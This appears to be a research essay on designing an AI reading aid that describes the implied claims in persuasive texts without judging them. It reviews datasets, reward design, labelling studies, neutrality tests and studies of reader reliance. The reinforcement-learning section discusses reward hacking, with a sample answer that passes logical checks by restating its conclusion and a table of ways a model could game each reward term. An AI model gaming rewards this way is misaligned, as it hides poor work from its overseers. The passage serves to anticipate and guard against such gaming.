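Ryu and colleagues used GAAR to create Arguinas, a dataset of 3,175 arguments with reconstructions. The arguments come from debating handbooks, newspaper columns and language models. On average, a reconstruction has about eight premises, 41% of them unstated in the original. Each argument has a debate title, such as "This House would ban all animal testing", and the model is prompted to work out the conclusion by taking a side on the title. A model trained on Arguinas therefore gets plenty of practice at supplying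 missing premises but little at inferring implied conclusions. For the school reply, the parent's question could play a similar role.

Ryu and colleagues left fallacious arguments out of their fine-tuning data because including them lowered scores on later tests, which contain mostly sound arguments. This is probably the wrong choice for a reading aid, since the model gets no training in reporting a bad argument without repairing it.

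The fine-tuned Qwen3-8B produced valid reconstructions 95.0% of the time, compared with 25.8% for the standard release with its reasoning mode off. But the judge rated the standard release's reconstructions as more faithful in 64.0% of comparisons, excluding ties. These differences can't be attributed to fine-tuning alone, because it started from an earlier version of Qwen3-8B that hadn't learned to follow instructions. Even so, the results suggest that a model can learn the form of a good reconstruction without learning to represent the text accurately.

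Arguinas was meant mainly to improve models' performance on seven other tests of critical thinking. Ryu and colleagues fine-tuned models on Arguinas first and then on each test's training questions. As controls, they trained some models on those questions alone and others on the Arguinas texts without their reconstructions. The table gives scores out of 100 for the smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on four of the tests.

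| Test | Test questions only | Arguinas texts first | Arguinas reconstructions first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the implicit premise | 86.5 | 88.3 | 90.8 |
| Deciding whether a legal argument is correct | 47.2 | 48.6 | 58.5 |
| Logical reasoning | 74.1 | 78.3 | 79.0 |
| Comparing the quality of two arguments | 39.4 | 41.1 | 41.0 |

Five of the seven gains over training on the test questions alone were statistically significant for this model. But for logical reasoning, most of the gain came from the argument texts alone. The reconstructions helped most on the legal questions, but there were only 98 of those questions, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 18 points. The first test uses Habernal and colleagues' original questions, without the mirrored copies that showed that BERT relied on word cues.

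Better scores on these tests do not show that a model would help readers more. In the tests, the model chooses an answer or judges an argument, and some directly score the accuracy of its verdicts. A model could become better at grading legal arguments without becoming any better at explaining what a newspaper column implies. Researchers would have to give its notes to readers to find out whether its explanations had improved.

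### Training on disagreement

Most training data gives one correct answer for each text, even when the annotators disagreed. Pastor and Oostdijk tested an alternative on their tweets. They trained one classifier on the majority's answer and another on *soft labels*, which record how likely each answer is.

Suppose the soft label gives a tweet a probability *q* of containing an enthymeme, and the classifier estimates that probability as *p*. A standard training penalty is

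*L* = −[*q* log *p* + (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)]

With a majority vote, *q* is always 0 or 1, so the classifier is penalized for any doubt. If two of three annotators see an enthymeme and *q* is 0.67, the penalty is lowest when *p* is also 0.67. Pastor and Oostdijk calculated *q* with a method that also estimates how reliable each annotator is, and they used a variant of this penalty that gives more weight to difficult cases.

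On 149 test tweets, soft labels raised recall of implicit cases from 0.608 to 0.706 and precision from 0.517 to 0.537. The gain in recall came from finding 36 of the 51 implicit tweets instead of 31, a difference of only five tweets. In cross-validation on the other 1,333 tweets, recall fell from 0.671 to 0.648, although precision rose. The two classifiers also used different penalties, and Pastor and Oostdijk accept that their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the disagreement.

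The classifier only detects enthymemes. A developer could extend the idea to writing notes by training a model on every annotator's reconstruction of a tweet, so that it learned to report more than one reading. For the school reply, such a note might say that some readers would rely on Eastgate's staffing and others on what the neighbours chose.

### Learning to ask questions

An aid can also leave a gap open by asking about it: "How many head teachers has Northfield had in the past five years?"

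*ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (Favero, Frases and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning entry in a competition to generate critical questions about contributions to debates. One small open model proposed several questions, and a second selected the most relevant. The same two-step method would suit a reading aid, which has to show only a few useful questions. But Favero and colleagues wanted questions that challenge "unsupported or vague claims". A model that looks for unsupported claims has to judge which claims lack support, even if it never tells the reader its judgement.

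Training on examples alone may not teach a model to ask good questions. *IntelliAsk* (2026) reports that fine-tuning did not improve a model's critical questions about research papers. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, with a separate *reward model* trained on human ratings to score the questions.

Omissions may be easier to teach, because researchers can create them. *Beyond Passive Critical Thinking* (2025) describes removing necessary information from school maths problems, then training models to ask for it. A developer could do the same with balanced comparisons of two schools by deleting one school's staffing record, and would then know in advance what the model should ask. The data would also need intact comparisons, so that the model didn't learn to ask for something every time.

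The analogy is limited because a maths problem can't be solved without a number it depends on, while a parent can sensibly choose a school without knowing every fact about it. A deleted fact may therefore not be worth asking about, even though it is certainly missing.

### What reinforcement learning would need

Fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate a reference answer, but an argument may have several faithful reconstructions. Ryu and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning might work better because it can reward any good answer. What the model learns then depends heavily on what the reward measures.

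A reward can depend on a verdict. In *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026), a model writes arguments for and against a claim, and other software combines them into a score for the claim's strength. The model earns the maximum reward when that score leads to the correct label for the claim. This makes sense for fact-checking, but an aid trained this way would learn to produce arguments that lead to the right verdict, whether or not the text contained those arguments.

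*Argunauts Training Phase III* (2025), an account of work in progress, instead uses rewards that a program can check. A reconstruction earns credit if it is valid, has no irrelevant premises and matches the passages that the model marked in the text. The article warns of *reward hacking*, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task properly, and one of its sample answers shows how easily this could happen. The answer reconstructs an argument that Super PACs, groups that raise and spend money on American elections, are increasing the power of wealthy interests. It makes the argument valid by adding a conditional that mostly restates the step from premises to conclusion. A model that always did this could satisfy the logical checks without finding any premise worth showing to a reader.

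A non-verdict aid would need a different reward. The one below is a design, not a result:

*R* = *F* − λ*V* − μ*D*

*F* measures faithfulness from 0 to 1. *V* is 1 if the note contains a verdict and 0 otherwise. *D*, also from 0 to 1, measures how differently the aid treats a text and a mirrored version that argues for the opposing side. The weights λ and μ set the size of the two penalties.

For implied conclusions, *F* could combine the two figures from the reader panel the way an F1 score combines precision and recall. In the school example, a note that listed both conclusions parents drew would score 1, and one that listed only "choose Northfield" would score 0.83. If the complete note also listed eight conclusions that no parent drew, its score would fall to 0.33. When readers draw no conclusion from a text, an empty note should score 1. A full version would also reward pointing out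 missing information, such as Northfield's staffing record.

During training, the model would write several notes on the same text. One common method, GRPO, makes notes that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The table shows how this might work for four notes on the school reply, with λ set to 1 and no difference in treatment. The notes and their faithfulness scores are invented for illustration.

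| Note | *F* | *V* | Reward | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This reply points you towards Northfield. You have Eastgate's staffing record but not Northfield's." | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | +0.6 |
| "This reply points you towards Northfield and implies that parents who choose Eastgate are careless." | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.2 |
| "This reply discusses two schools." | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| "This reply dishonestly pushes you towards Northfield." | 0.7 | 1 | −0.3 | −0.6 |

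The second note contains an invented insult, but training would still make that note more likely because its score is above the average of 0.3. A developer could prevent this by giving a much lower score to any note with an invented claim.

The main obstacle is measuring *F*. Training might require scores for many thousands of notes, far more than a panel of parents could provide, so software would have to do most of the scoring. Ryu and colleagues named the lack of a reliable enough evaluator as the key challenge and left reinforcement learning for future work. Other results support their caution. On the political speeches, BERTScore correlated only 0.40 with human grades. In *IntelliAsk*, a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned to predict people's ratings of questions averaged 36%.

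A judge that is right nine times out of ten may still not be good enough. Random errors would mostly slow the training down, but if the judge consistently favoured notes that sounded perceptive, the model would learn to sound perceptive. The model can take similar shortcuts with each part of the reward.

| Part of the reward | How a model could game it | A possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | It supplies whatever the judge finds plausible, such as a stock accusation for each type of text. | Compare the judge's scores regularly with those of new reader panels, and test whether it prefers the same notes without seeing the text. |
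| Penalty for verdicts | It hints at the verdict: "Readers may wonder why Northfield's record is missing." | Ask readers whether the note made them think the author was dishonest. |
| Equal treatment | It gives both texts the same empty note, or invents a fault in one to match a real one in the other. | Score the faithfulness of each note separately. |

If the weight λ is very large, the safest policy is to write notes so bland that nobody could mistake them for criticism. If λ is very small, a model can make an occasional accusation and still get a high reward when the judge scores the rest of the note well.

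Equal treatment also requires texts that mirror each other, and swapping party names may not be enough. A slogan hinting that the Left will open the borders relies on what voters already believe about the Left. If the slogan named the Right instead, many readers would be puzzled and draw no conclusion, so an aid should not give the two slogans the same note. Before using a pair in training, developers would need a reader panel to confirm that people draw opposite conclusions from the two texts.

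The penalty should apply only to such pairs. Real columns for and against speed cameras may differ in how much they leave unsaid, and an aid that had to comment equally often on each would then misrepresent at least one of them.

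## Whether a description can avoid being a verdict

A developer who wants to penalise verdicts has to be able to recognise them. A note on a persuasive text can pass judgment on four matters:

- truth: whether the text's claims are true or false
- inference: whether its reasons support its conclusion
- quality: whether it is fair, clear or well written
- intent: whether its author is honest, and what they were trying to achieve

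A text can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, an honest author can write an unfair column, and true reasons can fail to support a conclusion. The table sorts four candidate notes on the school reply.

| Candidate note | Verdicts it contains |
|---|---|
| "This reply is manipulative." | Intent and quality |
| "This reply misleadingly suggests that Northfield is the more stable school." | Truth and quality |
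| "Eastgate's three head teachers are no reason to choose Northfield." | Inference |
| "The reply does not say how many head teachers Northfield has had." | None in its wording |

"Misleadingly" implies that the suggestion is false, which nobody can know without Northfield's record. The note about inference is also too strong, because if most schools keep their head teachers longer than Eastgate does, Eastgate's record is some reason to prefer almost any other school. The parent can check the last note by rereading three sentences.

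Even the last note requires some judgment, because the aid has to work out what the reply states and what it leaves out. A non-verdict aid makes judgments about what a text contains and conveys, but avoids the four kinds listed above.

By this standard, a fallacy label is a verdict on an inference, even when it is hedged with a phrase like Skeptik's "This may be an example of". The name of an argumentation scheme, such as "argument from popular practice", is safer because it identifies a pattern of reasoning without implying that the reasoning fails.

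Several objections apply even to the last note in the table. If they succeed, stating what a text implies always involves judging it, and premise 3 of the case for the aid is false.

### Choosing what to mention

One objection concerns selection:

1. The reply leaves out countless facts, and the note mentions one.
2. The aid must therefore have ranked that omission above the others.
3. Ranking an omission as important means judging that the reply should have included the fact.
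4. So the note criticises the reply, however neutral its wording.

Steps 1 and 2 are hard to dispute, but step 3 is doubtful. Northfield's record can matter to the parent's decision even if the assistant had no way of finding it. The aid could use a rule based on the conclusion rather than the author's conduct, and mention a missing fact if a plausible answer would reverse the conclusion. That rule would cover Northfield's staffing record but not the colour of its uniform.

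Another option is to let readers choose which notes appear. Forethought suggests extending community notes, a feature of the social network X, to the whole internet. X attaches a note to a post when a large share of readers from across the political spectrum find the note helpful. This wouldn't work for a private reply, which has only one reader, and a correct note that annoyed one party's supporters might never appear.

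Choosing what to note in a text is not a verdict in itself, but a pattern of choices can look like one, even when the rule for choosing is impartial. If opponents of a new bypass leave more unsaid than its supporters do, the model will add more notes to their leaflets, and readers may treat the number of notes as a score. A developer could cap the number of notes per text, but the model would then leave out some that readers need.

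### Words that describe and condemn

Philosophers call words such as "cruel" and "brave" *thick* terms because they describe and evaluate at once. Many names for rhetorical techniques are thick, including some of the categories in Forethought's design. An aid can often use other words instead.

| Label | What it adds to the description | Plainer note |
|---|---|---|
| "Appeal to popularity" (as a fallacy) | The inference fails | "The reply gives other parents' choices as a reason." |
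| "Loaded language" | The word is unfair | "The column calls the plan a 'scheme'. The council calls it a 'programme'." |
| "Buried assumption" | The author hid it | "The argument needs this premise, which the text doesn't state." |

The objection is that readers will infer criticism even from a neutral description. Research on labels for AI-generated content gives this some support. The label "AI-generated" describes where content came from and leaves open whether it is accurate, yet *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg et al., 2025) found that it reduced belief in a post's claims by 0.14 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's ratings vary). "Manipulated" reduced belief by 0.27 and "False" by 0.23, though the difference between "AI-generated" and "False" was not statistically significant.

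For *Implied Authenticity Effect*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users posts with images and asked whether the events had really happened. The description "AI-generated" lowered ratings of the labelled images by 0.27 standard deviations, almost as much as the verdict "Misleading", which lowered them by 0.28. Pawelczyk and colleagues think that people treat any label as a general warning and pay little attention to its meaning. Neutral labels can also affect how people judge text. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports this effect in a representative sample of UK adults, who read an article with or without an AI label.

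The best reply is that these labels are very short. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, traced the distrust to readers' assumption that AI had done all the work. A tag reading only "unstated premise" would also leave readers to guess how serious the problem was. A full sentence about Northfield's staffing record tells them more, so it may cause less general suspicion, but nobody appears to have compared the two.

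### Weak premises in plain words

Suppose a friend advises, "Take an umbrella, it's going to rain," and an aid adds, "To follow this advice, you would have to accept that umbrellas keep people dry." The note is accurate but sounds sarcastic. By Grice's maxim of relation, a listener assumes that the premise is worth mentioning, and the obvious reason to mention it is that something is wrong with it. A note that states no verdict can therefore convey one by implicature, just as the school reply conveys its recommendation.

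An aid can cancel an implicature, as speakers do. For example, it could write, "The reply does not say how many head teachers Northfield has had. The assistant may not have had the figure." The second sentence removes the hint that the assistant was dishonest, but it makes the note longer, and some readers may take it as a defence of the assistant.

An aid can also word a premise as its supporters would. Anthropic wants its Claude models to pass an "Ideological Turing Test", meaning that they can describe each side of a political argument in terms that side would recognise and support (*Measuring political bias in Claude*, 2025). For the school reply, "Frequent changes of head teacher can unsettle a school" would pass, while "A school is only as good as its head teacher's length of service" would not. However, the author's supporters shouldn't have a veto over the wording, because campaigners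 who hint that the Left will open the borders might prefer "Voters deserve to know each party's plans", which leaves out the claim they are hinting at.

If a note states a premise faithfully and the argument then looks weak, the reader may have noticed a real weakness, and that verdict is the reader's own. The note contains a verdict only if its form adds suspicion that the premise doesn't deserve.

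Researchers could separate the effect of a note from the effect of a weak argument by adding notes to strong arguments too. If readers thought less of a sound argument after seeing one of its uncontroversial premises written out, the note itself would be working as a criticism. This could happen, since *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) describes earlier research in which measures against misinformation reduced belief in false claims but also made people more suspicious of authentic information.

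### Text without a note

Readers may also assume that sentences without a note have passed a check. Similarly, in *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) tested whether fact-check warnings on some claims increase belief in unlabelled ones.

The inference can be perfectly reasonable. Let *p* be the share of headlines that are true, and let *c* be the share of false headlines that fact-checkers catch and label. If the checkers never make mistakes, the probability that an unlabelled headline is true is

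*p* / [*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)]

The probability that an unlabeled headline is true is higher than *p* whenever checkers label any of the false ones. If half the headlines are true and checkers label half the false ones, the probability is 0.67. If they also label true headlines at the same rate *c*, it falls to *p*, because a missing label then means only that nobody has checked the headline. Pennycook and colleagues used a fuller model that also allows for errors by the fact-checkers.

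In their first experiment, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. Some saw no warnings, and the rest saw the warning "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the warnings lowered ratings of the headlines that carried them by about 0.032 and raised ratings of the headlines without them by 0.011. The side effect was about a third as large as the intended one. When the researchers asked some participants what a missing warning meant, 21.5% said that fact-checkers had verified the headline.

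The second experiment used a red "FALSE" stamp and asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing.

| False headlines | Would consider sharing |
|---|---|
| No stamps on any headline | 29.8% |
| Stamped "FALSE" | 16.1% |
| Unstamped, while others carried "FALSE" | 36.2% |

Pennycook and colleagues had told this group that unstamped headlines might be either true or unchecked, but the group still trusted them more. The extra trust was justified on average, since 16 of the 20 unstamped headlines were true, but it also extended to the four false ones. In a third group, which saw a "TRUE" stamp on many of the true headlines, the effect disappeared and even slightly reversed.

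Most later experiments with AI labels found similar effects. Pawelczyk and colleagues found that labels made unlabelled images seem more authentic, by about a fifth as much as they made labelled images seem less authentic. The increase was clearer for real photographs than for unlabelled AI images, but the study was too small to be sure of the difference. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports a similar effect in two experiments with 11,044 people. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites another experiment, in which labels on AI images made people more receptive to false claims illustrated with human-made images. Altay and Gilardi, however, found no significant effect of AI labels on unlabelled headlines. The effect is probably real but small, and it seems to depend on the material.

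A non-verdict note may cause less of it, since a note about a missing figure doesn't imply that anyone checked the other figures. But a parent who sees a note about Northfield's staffing may still assume that the claim about what most parents choose is sound. The remedy that worked for Pennycook and colleagues was to add "TRUE" stamps, which are verdicts. An aid that gives no verdicts could instead state its coverage beside the reply: "This note covers the comparison of the two schools. The aid has not checked the figures." The second experiment suggests that a general explanation at the start may not be enough. However, its participants had to assume that fact-checkers had approved some of the unstamped headlines, while the parent would know from the coverage note that no such check had happened.

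### When a claim is plainly false

The opposite objection is that an aid can mislead by withholding a verdict. A leaflet might say, "Deaths from measles had been falling for decades before the vaccine arrived." The sentence is accurate, but it implies that the vaccine made little difference to measles, which is false. An aid that wrote "The leaflet implies that the vaccine made little difference" would describe the text faithfully and still leave the reader with a dangerous mistake. If it added "Some people accept this and others don't," it would create a *false balance*, in which a refuted claim seems as credible as a well-supported one.

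Restating the claim might even make it more believable. People tend to judge statements they have seen before as truer than new ones, which psychologists call the *illusory truth effect*. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* reports the effect at ages from 5 to 80 and with many kinds of content, including headlines, rumours and marketing claims. *Illusory implications* concludes that incidental exposure to false statements can lead people to believe them. The usual experiments don't attribute the repeated statement to a leaflet or invite people to examine it, so a note that does both may have less of this effect. The risk is greatest for readers who hadn't noticed the implied claim until they read the note.

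A defender of the aid can answer that it need not check facts itself, because readers could ask for a separate fact-check, perhaps by pressing a button marked "Check this". They would then know when they were getting a verdict, and they could reject it without rejecting the description. The button would have to appear beside every factual claim, including the implied ones, because showing it only beside doubtful claims would be another kind of warning.

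This answer works well for the school reply, because the parent knows that a figure is missing and has good reason to want it. It works less well for the leaflet, because readers who trust the leaflet are the least likely to ask for a check. Persuasive falsehoods are also common in the texts the aid is meant for, as Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study of AI persuasion showed.

The developer could instead make an exception and have the aid correct claims that are known to be false and could seriously harm someone. But readers who know that the aid sometimes corrects errors can reasonably assume that the claims it leaves uncorrected are true, so the exception strengthens the implied truth effect for those claims. The exception is probably still worth making for false claims about vaccines. For most texts, it seems better to check claims when the reader asks, provided that the aid makes clear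 what it hasn't checked.

Withholding verdicts is easiest to defend when people disagree about values or the evidence is open to dispute, and much harder when the argument depends on a fact that anyone can look up.

### What developers ask of their models

AI developers draw a similar line in the documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions and, in general, unsolicited judgment or persuasion. Claude should use neutral terms where possible and present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. It should also be factually accurate on any topic, so these norms don't support treating the claim about measles as an open question.

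Anthropic includes these norms in the instructions that Claude receives at the start of a conversation in Anthropic's own app. It also uses reinforcement learning to reward responses that fit a list of character traits, one of which is to inform people without challenging their existing beliefs. A tool that describes a text without giving verdicts is in tension with this trait, because pointing out a figure the text omits encourages the reader to reconsider. That seems acceptable when the reader has asked for notes on a text, but it is harder to justify when a tool comments by default on everything a person reads.

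The original version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes the intended behaviour of its models, included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind." OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a later principle, "Seek the truth together", under which models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda. Reticence alone doesn't satisfy this principle, since users may need information they didn't request to make a good decision.

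According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company last updated the Model Spec on August 18, 2026, partly to clarify how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, the kind of content that the aid is meant to find. If an assistant had to comment on a premise it knew to be false, a strict non-verdict aid would need different instructions. Developers and users may be able to give such instructions, because OpenAI lets them override many of the Model Spec's guidelines. Anthropic likewise doesn't require companies that build on Claude to follow its norms on political even-handedness.

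These documents describe what developers want, but models don't always comply. Anthropic acknowledges that its instructions are "not a foolproof method". *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests OpenAI has published to measure how well models follow its document.

### Testing whether an aid is neutral

A developer can make "non-verdict" testable by listing barred judgments, comparing the tool's notes on mirrored texts, and asking readers to guess the tool's opinion.

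The list should give examples of each kind of verdict.

| Matter | Barred | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | "Eastgate has actually had only one head teacher." | "The reply gives the number as three." |
| Inference | "This doesn't follow." | "One way to get there is to accept that …" |
| Quality | "This is a balanced comparison." | "The reply gives a staffing record for one school." |
| Intent | "The assistant hides Northfield's record." | "The reply does not give Northfield's record." |

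Praise should be barred too, because if the aid praised some texts, readers would take its silence about others as criticism. Software can search notes for words like "fallacy", but it will miss verdicts implied by wording like "fails to mention" and "conveniently". At least two people should therefore independently mark the verdicts in the same sample of notes and report how often they agree.

For mirrored texts, developers can adapt Anthropic's published "Paired Prompts" test, which gives a model two requests on the same political topic from opposing sides, such as an essay for each party's healthcare policy. The test uses 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. As Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* explains, a second model reads both responses and judges whether A is better, B is better, or they are similarly helpful. A pair counts as even-handed if the second model gives "similarly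 helpful" a probability above 0.5.

| Model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

These models are now more than a year old. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also the grader, although it agreed with GPT-5's grades 92% of the time. Human graders agreed 85% of the time in a similar comparison. Models may be more consistent than people because they apply the instructions more carefully or share the same blind spots. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes one such blind spot in GPT-5, which sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

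To test a reading aid, researchers would have it write notes on two columns that make opposing cases in the same way, then ask the grader which note would leave a reader thinking worse of its column. They should also report the direction of any difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 94% leaves about 81 pairs that were not even-handed. The score would be the same whether the left-wing response was better in 41 of them and the right-wing one in 40, or one side's response was better in all 81, but only the second result would show an overall lean. Forethought's "flip tests" similarly swap the organisation or ideology attached to a position to check for a consistent skew.

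Equal treatment isn't enough, because an aid could be equally harsh to everyone. If it wrote "This column is propaganda" about both columns, it would pass the mirrored test. Readers can help detect judgments that the barred list and the mirrored texts miss. Anthropic already trains Claude towards the related goal of answering so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal.

Researchers could ask the model behind the aid whether it favours speed cameras, then show people its notes on two mirrored columns and have them guess its view. With 400 people and two possible answers, a result between about 45% and 55% correct would be consistent with chance. Another group should guess without seeing the notes, since people may already have ideas about which side AI systems take. The test would also need many topics, because a model's notes could reveal its view of immigration but not its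 view of cameras.

Overall accuracy can hide a problem. Suppose that 200 supporters and 200 opponents of speed cameras take the test for each of two aids.

| | Supporters who think the tool favours cameras | Opponents who think so | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid A | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Aid B | 20% | 80% | 50% |

Neither aid reveals a consistent opinion about cameras, but most of Aid B's readers think it is against their side, perhaps because they notice the notes on their own side's column more than those on the other. A developer could ask these readers which sentences gave that impression and rewrite the notes.

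## Whether the reader remains the judge

An aid could pass every test of neutrality and still leave its readers no better at judging what they read. It could also do so much for them that they stopped reading carefully. Premise 4 of the case for the aid is that readers judge a text better once they see its implied claims stated, and the conclusion is that they remain the judge. Researchers can test both by treating "being the judge" as three abilities:

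- The reader's belief follows the quality of the reasons. Parents accept a recommendation of Northfield more readily when the reply gives good grounds for it than when it gives poor ones.
- The reader can reject the aid when it is wrong. If a note claims that the reply gives no figure for Eastgate, the parent rereads the reply and ignores the note.
- The reader can still judge without the aid. After a month of notes, the parent can find the gap in a new reply alone.

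A reader needs accurate beliefs, the ability to judge claims without help, and the ability to tell good notes from bad ones. Copying the verdicts of a perfect fact-checker would give a reader very accurate beliefs, but the reader might be helpless if the checker failed or disappeared. A reader who ignored every note would never follow a bad one, but wouldn't benefit from a good one either.

Researchers can test whether belief follows reasons without a correct answer about which school is better. They could write two versions of the reply, one with staffing records for both schools and one with Eastgate's only, and measure how far each version moves a group of parents towards Northfield. Parents who care mainly about the length of the walk may not move at all, and they would be right not to. Random assignment would put about the same number of these parents in each group.

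### Measuring reliance

*Over-reliance* means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting it when it is right. The simplest measure of over-reliance is the share of the system's errors that people repeat. It can mislead, because some people would have made the same mistake without any help. Researchers can avoid this by recording a person's answer before and after the advice:

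Relative AI reliance = wrong answers that people correct after correct advice / all wrong answers followed by correct advice

Relative self-reliance = right answers that people keep after wrong advice / all right answers followed by wrong advice

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that help from a language model raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8% to 82.6%. Helpful changes to their answers outnumbered harmful ones by nearly five to one. Relative AI reliance was 64.3%. Relative self-reliance was 64.6%, which means that physicians abandoned a correct answer about 35% of the time when the model gave wrong advice. This is hard to see from the rise in accuracy alone, because the model was usually right.

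A note without a verdict gives readers no answer to copy, so researchers would have to define its errors differently. A note can attribute a claim to a text that doesn't convey it, or miss an implied claim or a gap. Researchers could plant both kinds of error and count how often readers' judgments got worse.

### Suspicion and sensitivity

Suppose people read 50 misleading persuasive texts and 50 sound ones. Unaided, they reject 30 of the misleading texts and 10 of the sound ones. With an aid, they reject 40 and 20. They make 70 correct decisions both times, because with the aid they reject ten more texts of each kind. A developer who counted only the misleading texts would report an improvement of ten.

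Signal detection theory, which according to Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, emerged from studies of radar operators in the Second World War, separates the two things that could have changed. It assumes that each text gives the reader some impression of being misleading. Misleading texts give a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap. The distance between their averages, measured in standard deviations, is the reader's *sensitivity*, written *d*′. The reader rejects any text whose impression exceeds a *threshold*, written *c*. If *H* is the share of misleading texts that the reader rejects and *F* is the share of sound texts, then

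*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.6) is 0.25 and *z*(0.2) is −0.84. The last row of the table adds an aid that does improve judgment.

| | Misleading texts rejected | Sound texts rejected | Correct decisions | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 30 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 70 of 100 | 1.1 | 0.29 |
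| Aid that raises suspicion | 40 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 70 of 100 | 1.1 | −0.29 |
| Aid that improves judgment | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 80 of 100 | 1.7 | 0 |

The suspicious readers reject texts more readily, but they are no better than before at telling the two kinds apart. This doesn't reduce their accuracy when half of the texts are misleading, but if only ten in 100 were, it would reduce their correct decisions from 78 to 62.

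Readers' threshold for accepting a text can also fall. If stating a text's conclusion makes the text more persuasive, as O'Keefe's results suggest, readers may become more willing to accept both sound and misleading texts.

Some experiments report sensitivity as the area under a curve, or *AUC*. This is the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen sound text above a randomly chosen misleading one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Like *d*′, it doesn't rise when people just become more doubtful of every text.

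### Whether learning about manipulation improves judgment

*Inoculation*, also called prebunking, teaches people about manipulation techniques before they encounter them, often through a game or a short video. Like the aid, it draws attention to how a message persuades, but the aid does so while the person reads a particular text.

Early experiments suggested that inoculation helped people spot fake news. Stafford describes a 2023 reanalysis of such studies that challenged this claim. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) report in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* that a reanalysis of inoculation games found players became more sceptical but no better at telling true from false. The second row of the table shows this pattern.

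In *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (2026), Simchon, Zipori and colleagues then reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos consistently improved discrimination. Co-author Sander van der Linden is a leading advocate of inoculation, but the analysis covers far more data than a single experiment and uses a measure that general suspicion can't inflate. The balance of evidence now favours some real improvement.

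Guo and colleagues ran a closer test of whether describing persuasion helps people judge it. They analysed 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages and sorted the persuasion strategies in them into 13 groups, such as appeals to authority and appeals to fear. They then assigned 749 American adults at random to one of five briefings:

- no briefing
- a prompt to think about accuracy
- the strategies, with practice at identifying them
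- a reminder that using a persuasion strategy doesn't make a claim false
- the strategies and the reminder together.

Each person rated the believability of 20 claims from 1 to 7. Seven claims were true, and a language model had written the 13 false ones. The main measure was the gap between a person's average ratings for true and false claims.

The full briefing widened this gap by 0.23 points compared with no briefing, which was not statistically significant. On claims about topics people found unfamiliar, the gain was 0.42 points, though the true gain could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.80. On familiar claims it was only 0.04. AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.80, which was barely significant. Average belief in true claims was 5.08 or 5.09 under all five briefings, so there was no sign of general suspicion.

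The same briefings had much larger effects when GPT-4o-mini took the readers' place. The full briefing widened the model's gap from 0.77 to 2.06 points. When Gemini 2.5 Flash received the strategies without the reminder, its gap fell from 0.88 to 0.44 because it became more doubtful of true claims but not of false ones. With the reminder, its gap rose to 1.96. People didn't show this problem, but adding "A sound argument can use this wording too" to a note about rhetoric would be an easy precaution.

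These results modestly support premise 4, since learning how messages persuade can improve judgment, at least on unfamiliar subjects. They also suggest that simulated readers will show far larger effects than real ones. The participants judged only whether short claims were true, not what a text implied or whether its reasons were good enough.

### Giving a verdict or giving evidence

Experiments on AI fact-checking more directly compare giving people a verdict with giving them material to reach their own. In an early example, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), some participants saw passages retrieved from other sources, some saw explanations from ChatGPT that included its prediction of whether the claim was true, and some saw arguments for and against the claim. The study found that people relied too much on the model when it was wrong.

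In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well people judge accuracy when shown different parts of the output from an AI fact-checker they had built. The fact-checker splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about them and reaches a judgment. Participants rated sentences from an AI system's answers as accurate or inaccurate. They were divided into ten groups of about 72 people. Nine groups each saw a different version of the output, and the tenth had no help. The researchers focused on 280 difficult sentences, where the fact-checker had low confidence and was right only about 60% of the time.

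| What people saw | Their accuracy when the AI was right | Their accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and judgments | 86% | Significantly lower than with no help |

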